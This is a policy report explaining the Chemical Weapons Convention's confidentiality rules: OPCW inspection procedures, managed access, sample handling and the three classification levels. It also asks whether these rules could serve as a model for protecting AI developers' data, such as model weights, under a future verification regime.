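# The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex: classification levels, remedies for breach, and their use as a model for protecting AI developer data

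## The Chemical Weapons Convention and why its inspectors hold secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a disarmament treaty, in force since 1997, that bans chemical weapons and gives international inspectors the right to check compliance. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They visit military depots and working chemical plants, where they learn things that governments and companies want to keep secret. The treaty's Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information (the Annex) sets the rules for handling this information, and the longer OPCW Policy on Confidentiality (the Policy) adds detailed working rules.

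### The ban and the bodies that run it

States negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. A late negotiating text, the Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), bars member states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else to do so. It also requires them to destroy any they have, along with the plants that made them. Member states have declared 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical weapons in all, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates.

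The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon goes beyond shells and bombs to include any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming or medicine and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. The definition depends on purpose because so many of these chemicals have ordinary uses. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. Satellite images cannot show whether a plant is supplying ink makers or producing weapons, so somebody has to go inside to check.

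A member state first declares what it has. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, the state reports whether it owns chemical weapons, where they are and how many. It also lists every plant that has made them since 1946, and the laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop them. Industry reports follow every year. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, these cover chemicals in three lists, or schedules, graded by danger and commercial use. Firms must report from 100 grams a year for warfare agents and from 30 tonnes a year for the widely traded chemicals of Schedule 3. Every member state has the same obligations, whether or not it has chemical weapons, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty treats nuclear-weapon states differently from the rest.

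Inspectors then routinely visit declared sites. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site in that state, declared or not.

All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties (the Conference), which adopts the OPCW's rules and appoints the Confidentiality Commission, a panel for disputes over confidentiality. A smaller elected body, the Executive Council, supervises the OPCW between the Conference's sessions and considers doubts about compliance. The staff, including inspectors, form the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat). The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* gives the Secretariat's head, the Director-General, "primary responsibility" for keeping confidential information safe. The treaty binds governments and reaches companies only through them. Each member state sets up a National Authority,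 which gathers data from the country's industry and deals with the OPCW.

### What an inspection gives away

Chemical firms depend heavily on secrecy because much of what they know is not patented. The Office of Technology Assessment gives several reasons. A patent requires publication, which helps rivals; some countries barely enforce patents; and a small improvement on a known process may not qualify for one. Yet a company's business often depends on such improvements, like a slightly better yield or a purer product, because the basic recipes for bulk chemicals are in the open literature.

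An inspector can learn much of this from a plant's materials, equipment and ordinary records. Labels on drums give the purity and supplier of the raw materials. Dials on a control panel show the temperature and pressure of a reaction. Residue from a valve can reveal what else the plant makes with the same equipment. A trained engineer who sees the pipework and has the diagrams can work out flow rates. The plant's books contain customer lists and production records.

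The United States tried to measure the risk in a trial inspection of a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, which it reported to the Geneva negotiators in August 1991. One team member, a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant, was assigned to spy. By looking around and reading plant records, the engineer learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, and it probably was, because the engineer had two and a half days, no inspection duties and lighter supervision than the rest of the team.

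The same study concluded that inspections would add only marginally to the espionage that chemical firms already faced. A government that wanted a process could bribe an employee more cheaply than it could plant an inspector and hope for an assignment to the right facility. A 1992 survey partly supports this. Of the 11 chemical companies that answered, eight reported attempts to take proprietary information, and current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents. But only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed across all industries responded, and firms with a theft to report had more reason to reply. The bribery argument also covers only deliberate spying. Inspectors talk to one another, and the study acknowledged that they could leak secrets unintentionally through shop talk. Recruitment offers no easy fix, because the people who best understand a chemical plant have usually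 worked for a chemical company.

American delegates talked a lot about protecting business data, but the Office of Technology Assessment notes that shielding national security information was "a much greater problem", especially in challenge inspections of military and intelligence sites. This concern influenced the treaty's scope. The chemical industry had proposed spreading random inspections over every plant able to make warfare agents, partly to share the burden. The United States at first favoured the idea, but pressed for a narrower definition after realising that routine inspectors would enter some highly sensitive military facilities.

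### How the negotiators came to write an annex

By the last stage of the talks, the big chemical companies supported the treaty. The main US trade association had backed a ban since 1978, partly because it would rather help write the rules than have them imposed. In September 1989, some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries gathered in Canberra, where diplomats met with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum grew out of the meeting and advised the negotiators in Geneva from then on. The forum's support was conditional, chiefly on careful inspection procedures and protection for business data.

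Some people in business were not reassured. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a session in the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's final round of hearings on the treaty, opened with a warning that foreign competitors could use inspections for industrial espionage.

The fullest contemporary account of the confidentiality problem is Ettore Greco's workshop paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) reported a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement, and reviewed how those agreements had dealt with the risk.

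The closest precedent was the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As under the Convention, an international staff visits commercial plants. IAEA rules forbade the staff to disclose industrial secrets, kept the information collected to a minimum, provided for examining some of it on the inspected state's premises, and put the agency's head in charge of the whole regime. The Annex has counterparts to all of these rules. The military treaties relied more on denying inspectors access. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, an escort could keep inspectors out of "sensitive points" and away from shrouded objects, but had to declare whether anything the treaty limited was inside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly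 kept inspectors out of missile factories, apart from monitoring at the gates, because the United States had refused anything more intrusive.

Greco concluded from the IAEA's experience that confidentiality rules can be so strict that outsiders have little reason to trust the inspectors' conclusions. The agency's staff had given little cause for complaint about leaks, but in 1991 critics complained that it had told the world too little, too late, about the spread of nuclear weapons.

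France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality in 1989 to bring together scattered provisions. Two years later the draft was still fragmentary. It did not clearly define the National Authorities' duties, classify breaches by type, or mention proposals from the companies whose plants inspectors would enter. The final Annex only partly addressed the last omission. Member states may identify sensitive equipment and suggest ways to protect it, but a company has to persuade its government to do this on its behalf.

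Challenge inspections were harder to agree on. Several non-aligned states resisted making them mandatory, and the US administration was moving towards a limited right of refusal. Britain ran four trial inspections at military sites, giving inspectors access to areas chosen at random, and concluded that inspectors could do their work without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored. The Annex adopted a compromise much like the one in the European forces treaty. A state may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates that it complies.

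### The order of the texts

Two provisions in the main text of the treaty set out the basic duties. Article VIII(5) requires the OPCW to inspect in the least intrusive way that is effective, to request only the data it needs, and to take "every precaution" to protect what it learns. Article VII(6) requires each member state to keep confidential any information it receives in confidence from the OPCW, and to use it only for the purposes of the Convention. The Annex elaborates on these duties in 23 paragraphs, and the OPCW writes all the rules below the Annex.

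| Text | Subject | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles VII(6) and VIII(5) | Basic duties of member states and of the OPCW | Member states, by formal amendment |
| Annex, Parts A and C | General principles; protection during inspections | Member states, by formal amendment |
| Annex, Parts B and D | Staff; breaches | Member states, with a shorter route for administrative or technical changes |
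| The Policy | Classification, handling, release, breach procedures | The Conference, on a proposal that reaches it through the Executive Council |
| Internal manual and directives | Day-to-day procedure in the Secretariat | The Director-General, within the Policy |

Formal amendment is nearly impossible if any member state objects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the member states must first agree to hold a special conference. A majority of all member states must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment. There is a shorter route, in which a change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect if no member state objects within 90 days. If one does object, the Conference decides. Article XV expressly excludes Parts A and C of the Confidentiality Annex from this route, so the principles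 that protect a state's secrets are about as hard to change as the ban on chemical weapons itself.

The Policy is easier to change. An expert group chaired by Antony Taubman of Australia finished the draft in June 1995, two years before the treaty took effect. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) records that the group had not settled compensation for losses from a leak, on which nobody had put forward further proposals, or how national courts would deal with the people responsible. The Conference still adopted the Policy in May 1997, and amended it substantially in 2005 and 2017. The OPCW's 2005 text requires the inspection manual, the handbook for declarations and the internal Manual of Confidentiality Procedure to follow the Policy's principles, with further practical detail in the Director-General's directives.

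The 2017 revision shows why the layers matter. The OPCW's security office had asked for reform, and the Director-General set up a task force. The OPCW (2017) then amended the Policy to bring it into line with established practice and newer information technology. The amendments removed diskettes and photographic negatives from the definitions and added digital images. They also extended the rights of inspected states to cover fact-finding missions and other deployments that are not inspections in the ordinary sense.

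In 1991 Greco had suggested writing the classification system into the Annex as an extra guarantee to member states. The draft at the time sorted information by who could see it: the public, member states, only the Secretariat, or no one outside the factory. The negotiators instead put the system in the Policy, where it became three levels ranked by the damage a disclosure would do. This gave states less certainty, but it let the Conference fix the rules without national parliaments having to ratify the changes.

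### What counts as confidential

Under the Annex, information can become confidential in two ways, whatever its subject. First, a member state can designate information that came from that state and refers to it, without having to show that disclosure would cause harm. Second, the Director-General can judge that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the state concerned or to the mechanisms for implementing the Convention. This second way covers information that a state forgot to mark, as well as information that no state would think to mark, such as the Secretariat's plans for an inspection.

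The current text of the Policy, OPCW (2017), lists four factors that the Director-General must weigh:

- the damage disclosure could do to a member state, its companies or citizens, the Convention or the OPCW;
- the advantage it could hand to a particular person, state or firm;
- what effective verification requires;
- the benefit of letting general information about the Convention circulate, so that people accept it and believe in it.

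A member state "could" consider the same factors when it makes its own designation, but it is not required to. The first two factors explicitly mention commercial firms, so a company's losses count. The company's government still decides whether to claim protection.

Information that fails the test still does not become public automatically. The OPCW publishes nothing it has obtained under the Convention unless a specific provision allows it, so even an unclassified document stays within the organisation until someone with authority approves its release.

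The OPCW describes the arrangement as a balance between the disclosure that gives others confidence and the protection of information irrelevant to the Convention, and says the two aims "are not necessarily in conflict". A government can often satisfy both, for example by hiding a catalyst recipe while still showing that a plant makes no nerve agent. When the aims do conflict, compliance takes priority under the Policy. A state may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation or to escape its duty to demonstrate compliance. It also cannot stop the OPCW from passing on what the Convention entitles other member states to see, including the declarations, however sensitive they are. During an inspection the state can argue that a fact is irrelevant, but if the team still disagrees after full consultation, the fact goes into the preliminary findings.

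So a member state decides how its information is classified but has much less control over whether it is shared. Chemical companies and defence ministries accepted those terms for process diagrams and depot plans. Companies that build AI models also have secrets, including model weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), training methods, computing records and unpublished test results. If states ever agreed to verify limits on AI, an international body might have to hold some of this data. The question for this report is whether the chemical weapons rules would protect it there.

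## What inspectors may collect and what stays at the site

Part C of the Annex and the matching sections of the Policy protect a site's secrets during inspections. The Convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, gives the step-by-step procedure. The inspected state hosts the inspectors and its officials escort them. Most of the rights below belong to the state, not the company.

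### Three kinds of information

Inspectors must handle a fact differently depending on whether it is relevant to compliance under their mandate (the Director-General's written instructions for that inspection). The OPCW distinguishes three cases in the Policy.

| Information | Illustration | What inspectors must do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to compliance | Production records for a declared chemical | Collect only what the mandate requires, and protect it at the level the host sets |
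| Irrelevant, but the host shows it or the team happens to see it | Settings for another product on a control panel | Make no record, pass nothing on, and return or destroy anything collected |
| Irrelevant, and the host withholds it | Files in a locked cabinet | Respect the refusal, if it fits the host's rights and duties under the Convention |

The Policy has no fixed list of relevant subjects because what is relevant depends largely on the site. Hosts also sometimes show irrelevant things on purpose. A government might open an unrelated workshop to prove that nobody makes weapons in it.

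The Annex forbids inspectors to record information they come across incidentally that is unrelated to compliance. The Policy also bars them from sharing it, even with colleagues on the same team. If some of it reaches The Hague anyway, by accident or because the host agreed, it gets the highest classification unless the host chooses another. Inspectors can still remember what they see, and the Monsanto engineer in the Luling trial learned a good deal just by looking around. The main protection against that kind of leak is the secrecy agreement that each inspector signs.

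### Before the inspection begins

The OPCW and member states negotiate individual facility agreements for some sites. Under the OPCW Annex, each agreement must specify which areas inspectors may enter and what they may do there. It also covers sampling, access to records, use of instruments and on-site storage of confidential papers. Where no agreement exists, general guidelines apply, and the team should encourage the host to classify information as it comes up.

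Chemical firms strongly supported these agreements during the negotiations because each could be tailored to a particular plant. Greco considered the system too costly and discussed a Swedish proposal to move away from it. Sweden pointed out that without the agreements the Secretariat would not need to store detailed information about the plants. This is a real drawback, because an agreement that limits what inspectors see on site also leaves the Secretariat in The Hague with a detailed file on the plant.

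When the team enters the country, host officials can check its equipment against an approved list and exclude anything that does not match. At the plant, company staff brief the inspectors for no more than three hours. An hour is usually enough, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect a visit. Companies do not declare their plants' processes, so the inspectors arrive knowing little about them, and the briefing itself discloses information.

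At this point the host can identify what it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but that does not put it off limits. Inspectors must consider any protections the host proposes, at any stage, but they do not have to agree to them.

### Access and note-taking

Inspectors choose what to look at, and in Britain they typically ask to see control rooms, disused plants, laboratories, warehouses and first aid rooms. They also go through the company's books to check that the amounts of a declared chemical that the plant bought, made, used, sold and lost add up. At a Schedule 2 plant, this check covers the three previous calendar years and the current year to date. The supporting papers include sales invoices and delivery notes, so information can be both relevant to compliance and commercially sensitive. In practice, the duty to collect the minimum restricts what inspectors take away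 much more than what they read.

The host can watch everything the team does and request copies of the data it gathers. Staff of the host or the company normally take any photographs inside the plant at the inspectors' request, and each side keeps a copy. The host can object when inspectors ask employees questions it considers irrelevant. The team leader can then insist by putting the question in writing, and the team can note any refusal in its report. Between sessions, the inspectors lock and seal their workroom to protect their equipment and the plant's information.

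At especially sensitive places, the host and the inspectors negotiate how much the team will see, an arrangement called managed access. The Convention's negotiators developed it for challenge inspections, and Part X of the Verification Annex gives examples. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The UK government suggests that companies use similar methods during ordinary inspections.

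Another method is random selective access, in which inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings to enter. The host keeps most of the site closed but cannot predict which parts inspectors will see. Keeping buildings closed also makes violations easier to miss. If one of 20 buildings held weapons, inspectors who picked five at random would have only a one-in-four chance of choosing it.

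In a challenge inspection, a host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would raise suspicions and lead to more requests for information.

National law can add obstacles. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention, it required the government to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses consent. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, while a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. U.S. law also lets the President block a challenge inspection. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* that supporters of the treaty believe this power violates one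 of its basic premises.

Nobody knows how managed access would work against a government that was hiding weapons. The UK government and BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that hosts inspections of American companies, report that no challenge inspection has ever taken place, though Britain and some other states have run practice exercises with the OPCW.

### Documents under lock and key

Under the Annex, photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one facility may stay there under lock and key. Keeping them on site means they cannot leak from the Secretariat in The Hague. The Policy applies the same approach to process flow diagrams, detailed process data and customer lists. Inspectors use these documents during the visit and leave them behind, so the Secretariat never has to classify them. Inspectors must still give them the highest level of protection while working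 with them.

The OPCW's template for preliminary findings, which the UK government reprints, has a column that records whether the inspectors took an item away or left it on site in a jointly sealed container. Either side can later check the seal to see whether the other has opened the container.

The 1991 draft had a separate category for information confined to the plant. The final text made this an option, under which the papers "may" stay there. Greco had complained that the draft named three possible storage places (the OPCW, the National Authority and the facility) without any criteria for choosing between them, and the Annex still has none. Storage at the plant should meet the Secretariat's minimum standards, but only "to the extent practicable". This qualification probably matters little to the host, which is guarding its own papers.

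### Samples

Nobody can black out the sensitive parts of a sample, as they could with a document. The Policy recognises that a laboratory looking for evidence of weapons may find unrelated confidential information. It also counts chemicals carried by dust and filters as information.

The host keeps a large role in sampling. Host or plant staff take the samples while inspectors watch, unless the two sides have agreed that the inspectors may take them. Analysis takes place on site where possible, and the host may attend and keep part of each sample. In a challenge inspection, the host can also restrict the analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's three schedules and their breakdown products, rather than identifying everything in the sample. The Convention's ban also covers weapons made from unlisted chemicals, so a restricted test could miss one.

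The team can send samples to outside laboratories designated by the OPCW if it considers it necessary. At least two laboratories must analyse them, which guards against mistakes but means that secrets could leak from more places. The Director-General is responsible for keeping the samples confidential. Each laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement, and the Secretariat must account for the samples. The Policy also calls for procedures to tell the host when a laboratory has destroyed or returned its samples.

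Laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, one that fails can lose its designation, temporarily or permanently, and can then no longer receive authentic samples. These tests measure analytical skill, so passing them is no evidence that a laboratory can protect confidential information.

The United States does not let samples collected on its territory go to laboratories abroad. The Senate made its approval conditional on a promise to this effect, to protect national security and business secrets, and Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, certified it. The condition is hard to reconcile with the Verification Annex, under which the inspectors decide whether outside analysis is necessary and the Director-General selects the laboratories.

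The Congressional Research Service reported that the treaty's supporters object to the restriction because it undermines confidence in verification and may give other countries an excuse to do the same. The first objection seems right, since a government that was cheating could more easily pressure a laboratory in its own territory than one abroad. Britain is less restrictive. It treats sending samples to designated laboratories as a last resort that requires its National Authority's agreement, but it tells companies that no member state can refuse sampling and analysis.

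### The report and departure

Within 24 hours of finishing, the team must give the host its preliminary findings in writing. It must also hand over a list of any samples it wants to take away, with copies of the written information and data. The host's representative countersigns the document to show that they have seen it, which does not imply agreement. In Britain, officials and the company first review a draft and can suggest changes if it contains sensitive business information.

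Under the Policy, the team must return or destroy anything it gathered but did not list and copy, because such material is presumed irrelevant. Material that the host considers confidential may leave the site only if the host has received a copy or given its consent. The host therefore has no veto once it has a copy, but it knows exactly what the OPCW holds. British practice is stricter. Officials check that the team has erased its hard drives and is taking no documents without the plant's full consent.

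Inspectors can also carry information out by accident, for example as residue on clothing or in an instrument. The Policy provides for several physical measures:

- extra cleaning of the equipment;
- changing clothes before or after a particular activity;
- leaving personal belongings outside an area;
- sending equipment to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination, with someone from the host state watching if it wishes;
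- leaving detachable parts of the equipment at the site;
- leaving the equipment itself behind, once the two sides have explored every other option.

If the host keeps inspectors' equipment at the site, this could easily conflict with their immunity, which normally protects their approved instruments. The host must therefore respect that immunity and may not use any of these measures to delay the inspection.

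The inspectors complete their final report within ten days. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the host can attach written comments before the report goes to the Director-General. If necessary, the Secretariat must put the information into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the host.

### Who decides what is relevant

Most of these protections depend on which information counts as relevant, and the host and the inspectors may disagree about that. In 1991, Greco noted that the negotiators had not decided whether the inspection team, the Director-General or the inspected state should make the final decision in a lasting dispute over access.

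Under the final rules, the host controls physical access, and if it refuses access, the inspectors can only negotiate and report the refusal. The inspectors have the final say over their preliminary findings, because the host may not object to a fact that they still consider relevant after full consultation. The Policy doesn't provide for a neutral party to decide objections, so the inspectors rule on objections to their own work. The host can still set the classification and add comments.

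The ban on objections applies only "within the framework of existing obligations" to demonstrate compliance. A host could therefore argue that the disputed fact lies outside those obligations, though it would have to persuade the same inspectors.

After a challenge inspection, the host gets another chance to protect confidential information. Within 20 days, it sees a draft of the final report and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that should not circulate outside the Secretariat. The Secretariat must make the changes "wherever possible", but at its own discretion. Even if the Secretariat agrees, its own staff still have the information.

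A host with something to protect should therefore raise the issue early, while it can still cover the equipment or close the room. But if it withholds so much of the plant or its records that inspectors cannot check the declaration and rule out the production of Schedule 1 chemicals, the OPCW may record an "uncertainty". The UK government describes this as very rare and warns that it suggests to every other member state that the country is violating the Convention. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

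## The three classification levels and who assigns them

Once information leaves a plant for The Hague, its protection depends largely on its classification level. The Policy's three levels, from least to most sensitive, are OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected and OPCW Highly Protected. The "OPCW" prefix prevents confusion with national markings, since many governments have their own "Restricted" level.

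A classification level determines how carefully people must handle information. Who may see the information depends instead on need to know, the rule that access requires a defined task. For example, other member states are entitled to read a declaration even if it is Highly Protected.

### How the levels differ

Information qualifies for a level if its unauthorised disclosure could cause the harm specified for that level, either to the Convention or to the interests of a member state, company, government body or citizen.

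| Level | Harm to the Convention | Harm to someone's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Disclosure "would be prejudicial" to its effectiveness or credibility | Disclosure would be prejudicial to them |
| Protected | Disclosure "may cause substantial damage" to its effectiveness or credibility | Disclosure may cause them substantial damage |
| Highly Protected | Disclosure "would cause serious damage" to its effectiveness, credibility, aims or purpose | Disclosure would cause them serious damage in terms of national security or commercial secrecy |

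The OPCW does not define "prejudicial", "substantial" or "serious", in monetary or any other terms. The words clearly form a scale, but two careful officials could classify the same document differently.

The criteria also differ in how likely the harm must be. Restricted and Highly Protected apply when disclosure "would" do harm, while Protected applies when it "may". Read literally, a document whose leak had an even chance of ruining a company would belong at Protected, because nobody could say the leak would cause serious damage. The drafters probably did not intend this, since one of their examples of Highly Protected information is a process flow diagram, and a leaked diagram might do no harm if no competitor saw it.

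Officials choose a level by weighing the damage that disclosure could do and the advantage it could give to a particular person, state or firm. These are two of the four factors that decide whether information is confidential. Officials do not consider another of the four, the benefit of informing the public, at this stage. The advantage factor is hard to apply because the criteria for the levels cover only harm. Suppose a leaked process greatly helps a firm in a country where the owner sells nothing. The owner may lose nothing, so the criteria don't make clear which level applies.

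### What belongs at each level

The Policy illustrates the criteria with lists of information that "might be" classified at each level.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Declarations that the state considers this sensitive; general reports on the results of verification; information due to all member states; routine confidential letters; internal working papers and management information |
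| Protected | Declarations that the state considers this sensitive; unpublished information about production processes and products; general information about sales and costs; inspection reports and plans, including inspectors' travel arrangements; facility agreements; the Secretariat's evaluations of declarations and reports |
| Highly Protected | Declarations that the state considers this sensitive; samples and the results of their analysis; process flow diagrams; photographs and plans of a site; specific process settings; lists of customers and the quantities each one bought; especially sensitive material that a state chooses to provide |

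Declarations appear at all three levels because their sensitivity varies. A competitor might learn very little from a declaration that a small plant makes a common industrial chemical, while a declaration of a chemical weapons depot could help a thief. But the Policy lets the state choose the level without specifying what would justify each one, so the examples do not help anyone apply the criteria to declarations.

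For most business information, the level rises with the amount of detail. A plant's general costs are Protected, while a list of its customers and the amounts they bought is Highly Protected. Similarly for technology, a description of a process is Protected, while its exact settings are Highly Protected.

The Restricted level also covers the Secretariat's affairs, including management information whose disclosure "might hamper" its work. Almost any organisation could say the same of most of its internal papers. A member state's secrets and the Secretariat's office business can therefore have the same mark, although the reasons for protecting them are different.

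The levels apply to investigations of chemical attacks as well as to industrial data. The best-known leak involved the OPCW's inquiry into Douma, Syria, and the OPCW investigated the leak under the Policy's procedures for breaches (OPCW, 2020).

### Who chooses the level

A member state chooses the level for information it supplies. It "should" consider the criteria, but the examples do not limit its authority, and no one at the OPCW can overrule it. Two governments can therefore put identical plant data at different levels. This is hard to reconcile with the Annex, which calls for criteria "to be applied uniformly". But the same paragraph also requires the system to protect the rights of the states that supply information, and the Policy clearly gives this more weight.

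Companies have no formal role in the decision. Member states and senior Secretariat staff can ask for a change of level, but a company has to go through its own government.

When one state supplies information about another, for example to support a request for a challenge inspection, the Director-General decides whether the information is confidential. The supplier cannot decide this itself because the information refers to another state. If the information is confidential, the Policy lets the supplier choose the classification level, and nobody can lower that level without the supplier's written consent. The state under suspicion has no equivalent right over the document.

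When the Secretariat produces information, the author assigns it a provisional level, taking into account the levels of related documents the OPCW already holds. Branch heads supervise the marking. The Director-General or a delegate then has the authority to set the definitive level.

### Unmarked information

States sometimes send the Secretariat information that appears confidential but has no classification marking. The unit that receives it must assign a provisional level, with help from the Office of Confidentiality and Security if necessary, and promptly ask the state to confirm, change or remove that level.

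The rule is stricter during inspections. If a host reveals something sensitive without specifying a level, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected until the host tells them otherwise. They must treat an inspection report the same way if they do not know how sensitive the host considers its contents. A host can settle the levels in advance in a facility agreement. It can also set an initial level during the inspection, which takes effect immediately and still applies when the information reaches the Secretariat.

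The stricter rule makes sense because inspectors often cannot tell what matters to a competitor. An inspector who has never worked with a particular catalyst might see nothing unusual in a temperature reading that the company spent years finding. Overprotecting that reading for a few days does little harm, but the harm grows if nobody consults the host and the information keeps the highest level.

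### Documents that draw on other documents

When Secretariat staff write a document from confidential sources, they must classify it at least as high as its most sensitive source. A report based on nine Restricted papers and one Highly Protected paper is therefore Highly Protected.

A document that combines sources can also be more sensitive than any of them. Suppose one Protected paper gives the amount of raw material a plant used in a year and another gives the amount of product it made. Together they reveal the plant's yield, the kind of small advantage that chemical companies try to keep secret. Whoever writes a report containing both figures should classify it higher than either paper.

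The inheritance rule can also set a level too high, because it depends on where information came from, not how much of it the new document reveals. For example, if an analyst adds up the quantities in a Highly Protected customer list, the total identifies no customers, but it still starts at Highly Protected if it counts as confidential at all. To lower the level, someone has to ask the originating state to agree, or ask the Director-General or the head of the Office of Confidentiality and Security to authorise an exception.

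The Policy offers two optional ways to limit the effect on long documents. Authors can mark each paragraph with its own level, so staff can easily separate and circulate the less sensitive parts. They can also put everything confidential in an annex and leave the main text unclassified. In both cases the cover of the whole document must show the highest level inside.

### How long a level lasts

A state can specify how long a level will last when it supplies information. If it does not, the duration is unlimited.

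The Policy provides for reviews of classifications but sets no timetable. States, the Director-General and others "may need" to keep classifications under review, partly to reduce the stock of old material that is no longer sensitive. When the OPCW disposes of old records, the Director-General may ask the originating states to agree in writing to declassify them. The Director-General must review the classification levels of the Secretariat's own information "from time to time".

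The rules for changing a level depend on where the information came from:

- **Information from a member state.** The state can ask to raise or lower the level. The Director-General may discuss the consequences with the state first, but must carry out the request. Nobody else can change or remove the level without the state's written consent, even if the information has since become part of a Secretariat document.
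- **Information from the Secretariat.** The Director-General can change the level by applying the criteria again. To declassify information that refers to a member state, and whose level partly reflected this, the Director-General needs that state's written consent.

Any request for a change should be based on a clear operational need, whether it comes from the originating state, another state that received the document, or senior Secretariat staff. But the Policy gives the Director-General no power to refuse a request from an originating state that fails to show this need.

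Information can also become less sensitive as staff revise it. The Policy gives the example of a draft report on compliance, which may be more sensitive than the final version. An early draft might raise a suspicion that turns out to have an innocent explanation. The Secretariat can cut sensitive material from an inspection report and give the shorter version a lower classification, so more people can see it.

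Even if the state cooperates, a historian can read an old inspection report only after separate decisions to declassify it and to release it.

### The OPCW Official mark

Until recently, the Secretariat had no uniform mark for information below Restricted. Odette Melono, the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, announced one on 15 May 2024 in the *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024). All unclassified material handled by the OPCW would now be marked OPCW Official, and procedures for the other three levels would not change.

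Melono called OPCW Official a new classification level, which is a little confusing because the material it covers is by definition unclassified, though not public. The Policy still has only three levels. It already allowed staff to mark unclassified information "appropriately", so the Secretariat could introduce the new mark through its internal procedures without asking the Conference for an amendment.

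According to Melono, the purpose was uniformity. Before the change, a paper with no mark might have been unclassified, or its author might have forgotten to mark it. If every paper must have a mark, a missing mark means someone made a mistake.

The OPCW's annual report for 2023 recorded 26 investigations into incidents that became breaches, of which 25 came from handling errors by member states and did little harm (OPCW, 2024). The number had risen that year, and the OPCW listed among its responses a new information classification policy, very likely the one that introduced OPCW Official. The new mark should help staff and governments recognise what is unclassified, but it does not stop an official from mishandling a correctly marked document.

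### An invented inspection

This example shows how the rules work together. A company in an imaginary member state makes thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can also be made into mustard agent. Last year it made 400 tonnes, sold 380 tonnes to 12 customers and kept 20 tonnes in storage.

The government declares the 400 tonnes to the OPCW and marks the declaration Protected. Another government with a similar plant might choose Restricted, and both choices would be valid. In its guidance, the OPCW (2008) asked member states not to send classified material by e-mail, post, courier or fax, because it could not guarantee that nobody had read the material on the way. If a state used one of these methods anyway, the Secretariat protected the document from the moment it arrived.

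Suppose inspectors ask to see how a plant's pipes and reactors connect. The company gives them a flow diagram with no classification marking, so the team treats it as Highly Protected. The inspectors use it to check that nothing leads to undeclared equipment, then leave it in a locked cabinet at the plant. It never reaches the Secretariat or receives a formal OPCW classification. If the host had let the inspectors take a copy, the government could have classified it at any level.

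**The sample result.** The team takes a sample from a reactor and finds thiodiglycol but no warfare agents. In practice, only 49 of the 1,723 industry inspections that the OPCW carried out from 2015 to 2023 included sampling and analysis, and just two of those 49 took place after 2019. The Policy's examples put the result at Highly Protected. The government might prefer a lower level, since the result helps to clear the company and the government may want other states to hear about it. It can choose Restricted, but suppose nobody at the ministry thinks about it and the result stays at Highly Protected.

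The inspectors check the company's sales against its declaration. They add up the purchases of the 12 customers on its customer list, get 380 tonnes, and find the other 20 tonnes in a storage tank. The list is Highly Protected, so they leave it at the plant. They want to put the 380-tonne total in their report, and the host tells them to treat that figure as Protected.

Inspection reports are normally Protected, and most of the final report fits that level. But the paragraph on the sample is Highly Protected, so the whole report must have that mark on its cover. Each paragraph also has its own mark, so the Secretariat can circulate the rest at the lower level. The government does not specify how long the classification lasts. Thirty years later the plant has closed and the company no longer exists, but the report is still Highly Protected because nobody has asked the government to change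 it.

### How much the OPCW holds

The Director-General must report to the Conference every year on how the Secretariat handles confidential information. Under the Policy, the report should estimate how many confidential items the Secretariat received, produced, stored and passed on. It does not have to break these numbers down by classification level, so a report could meet the requirements without showing how many items are Highly Protected.

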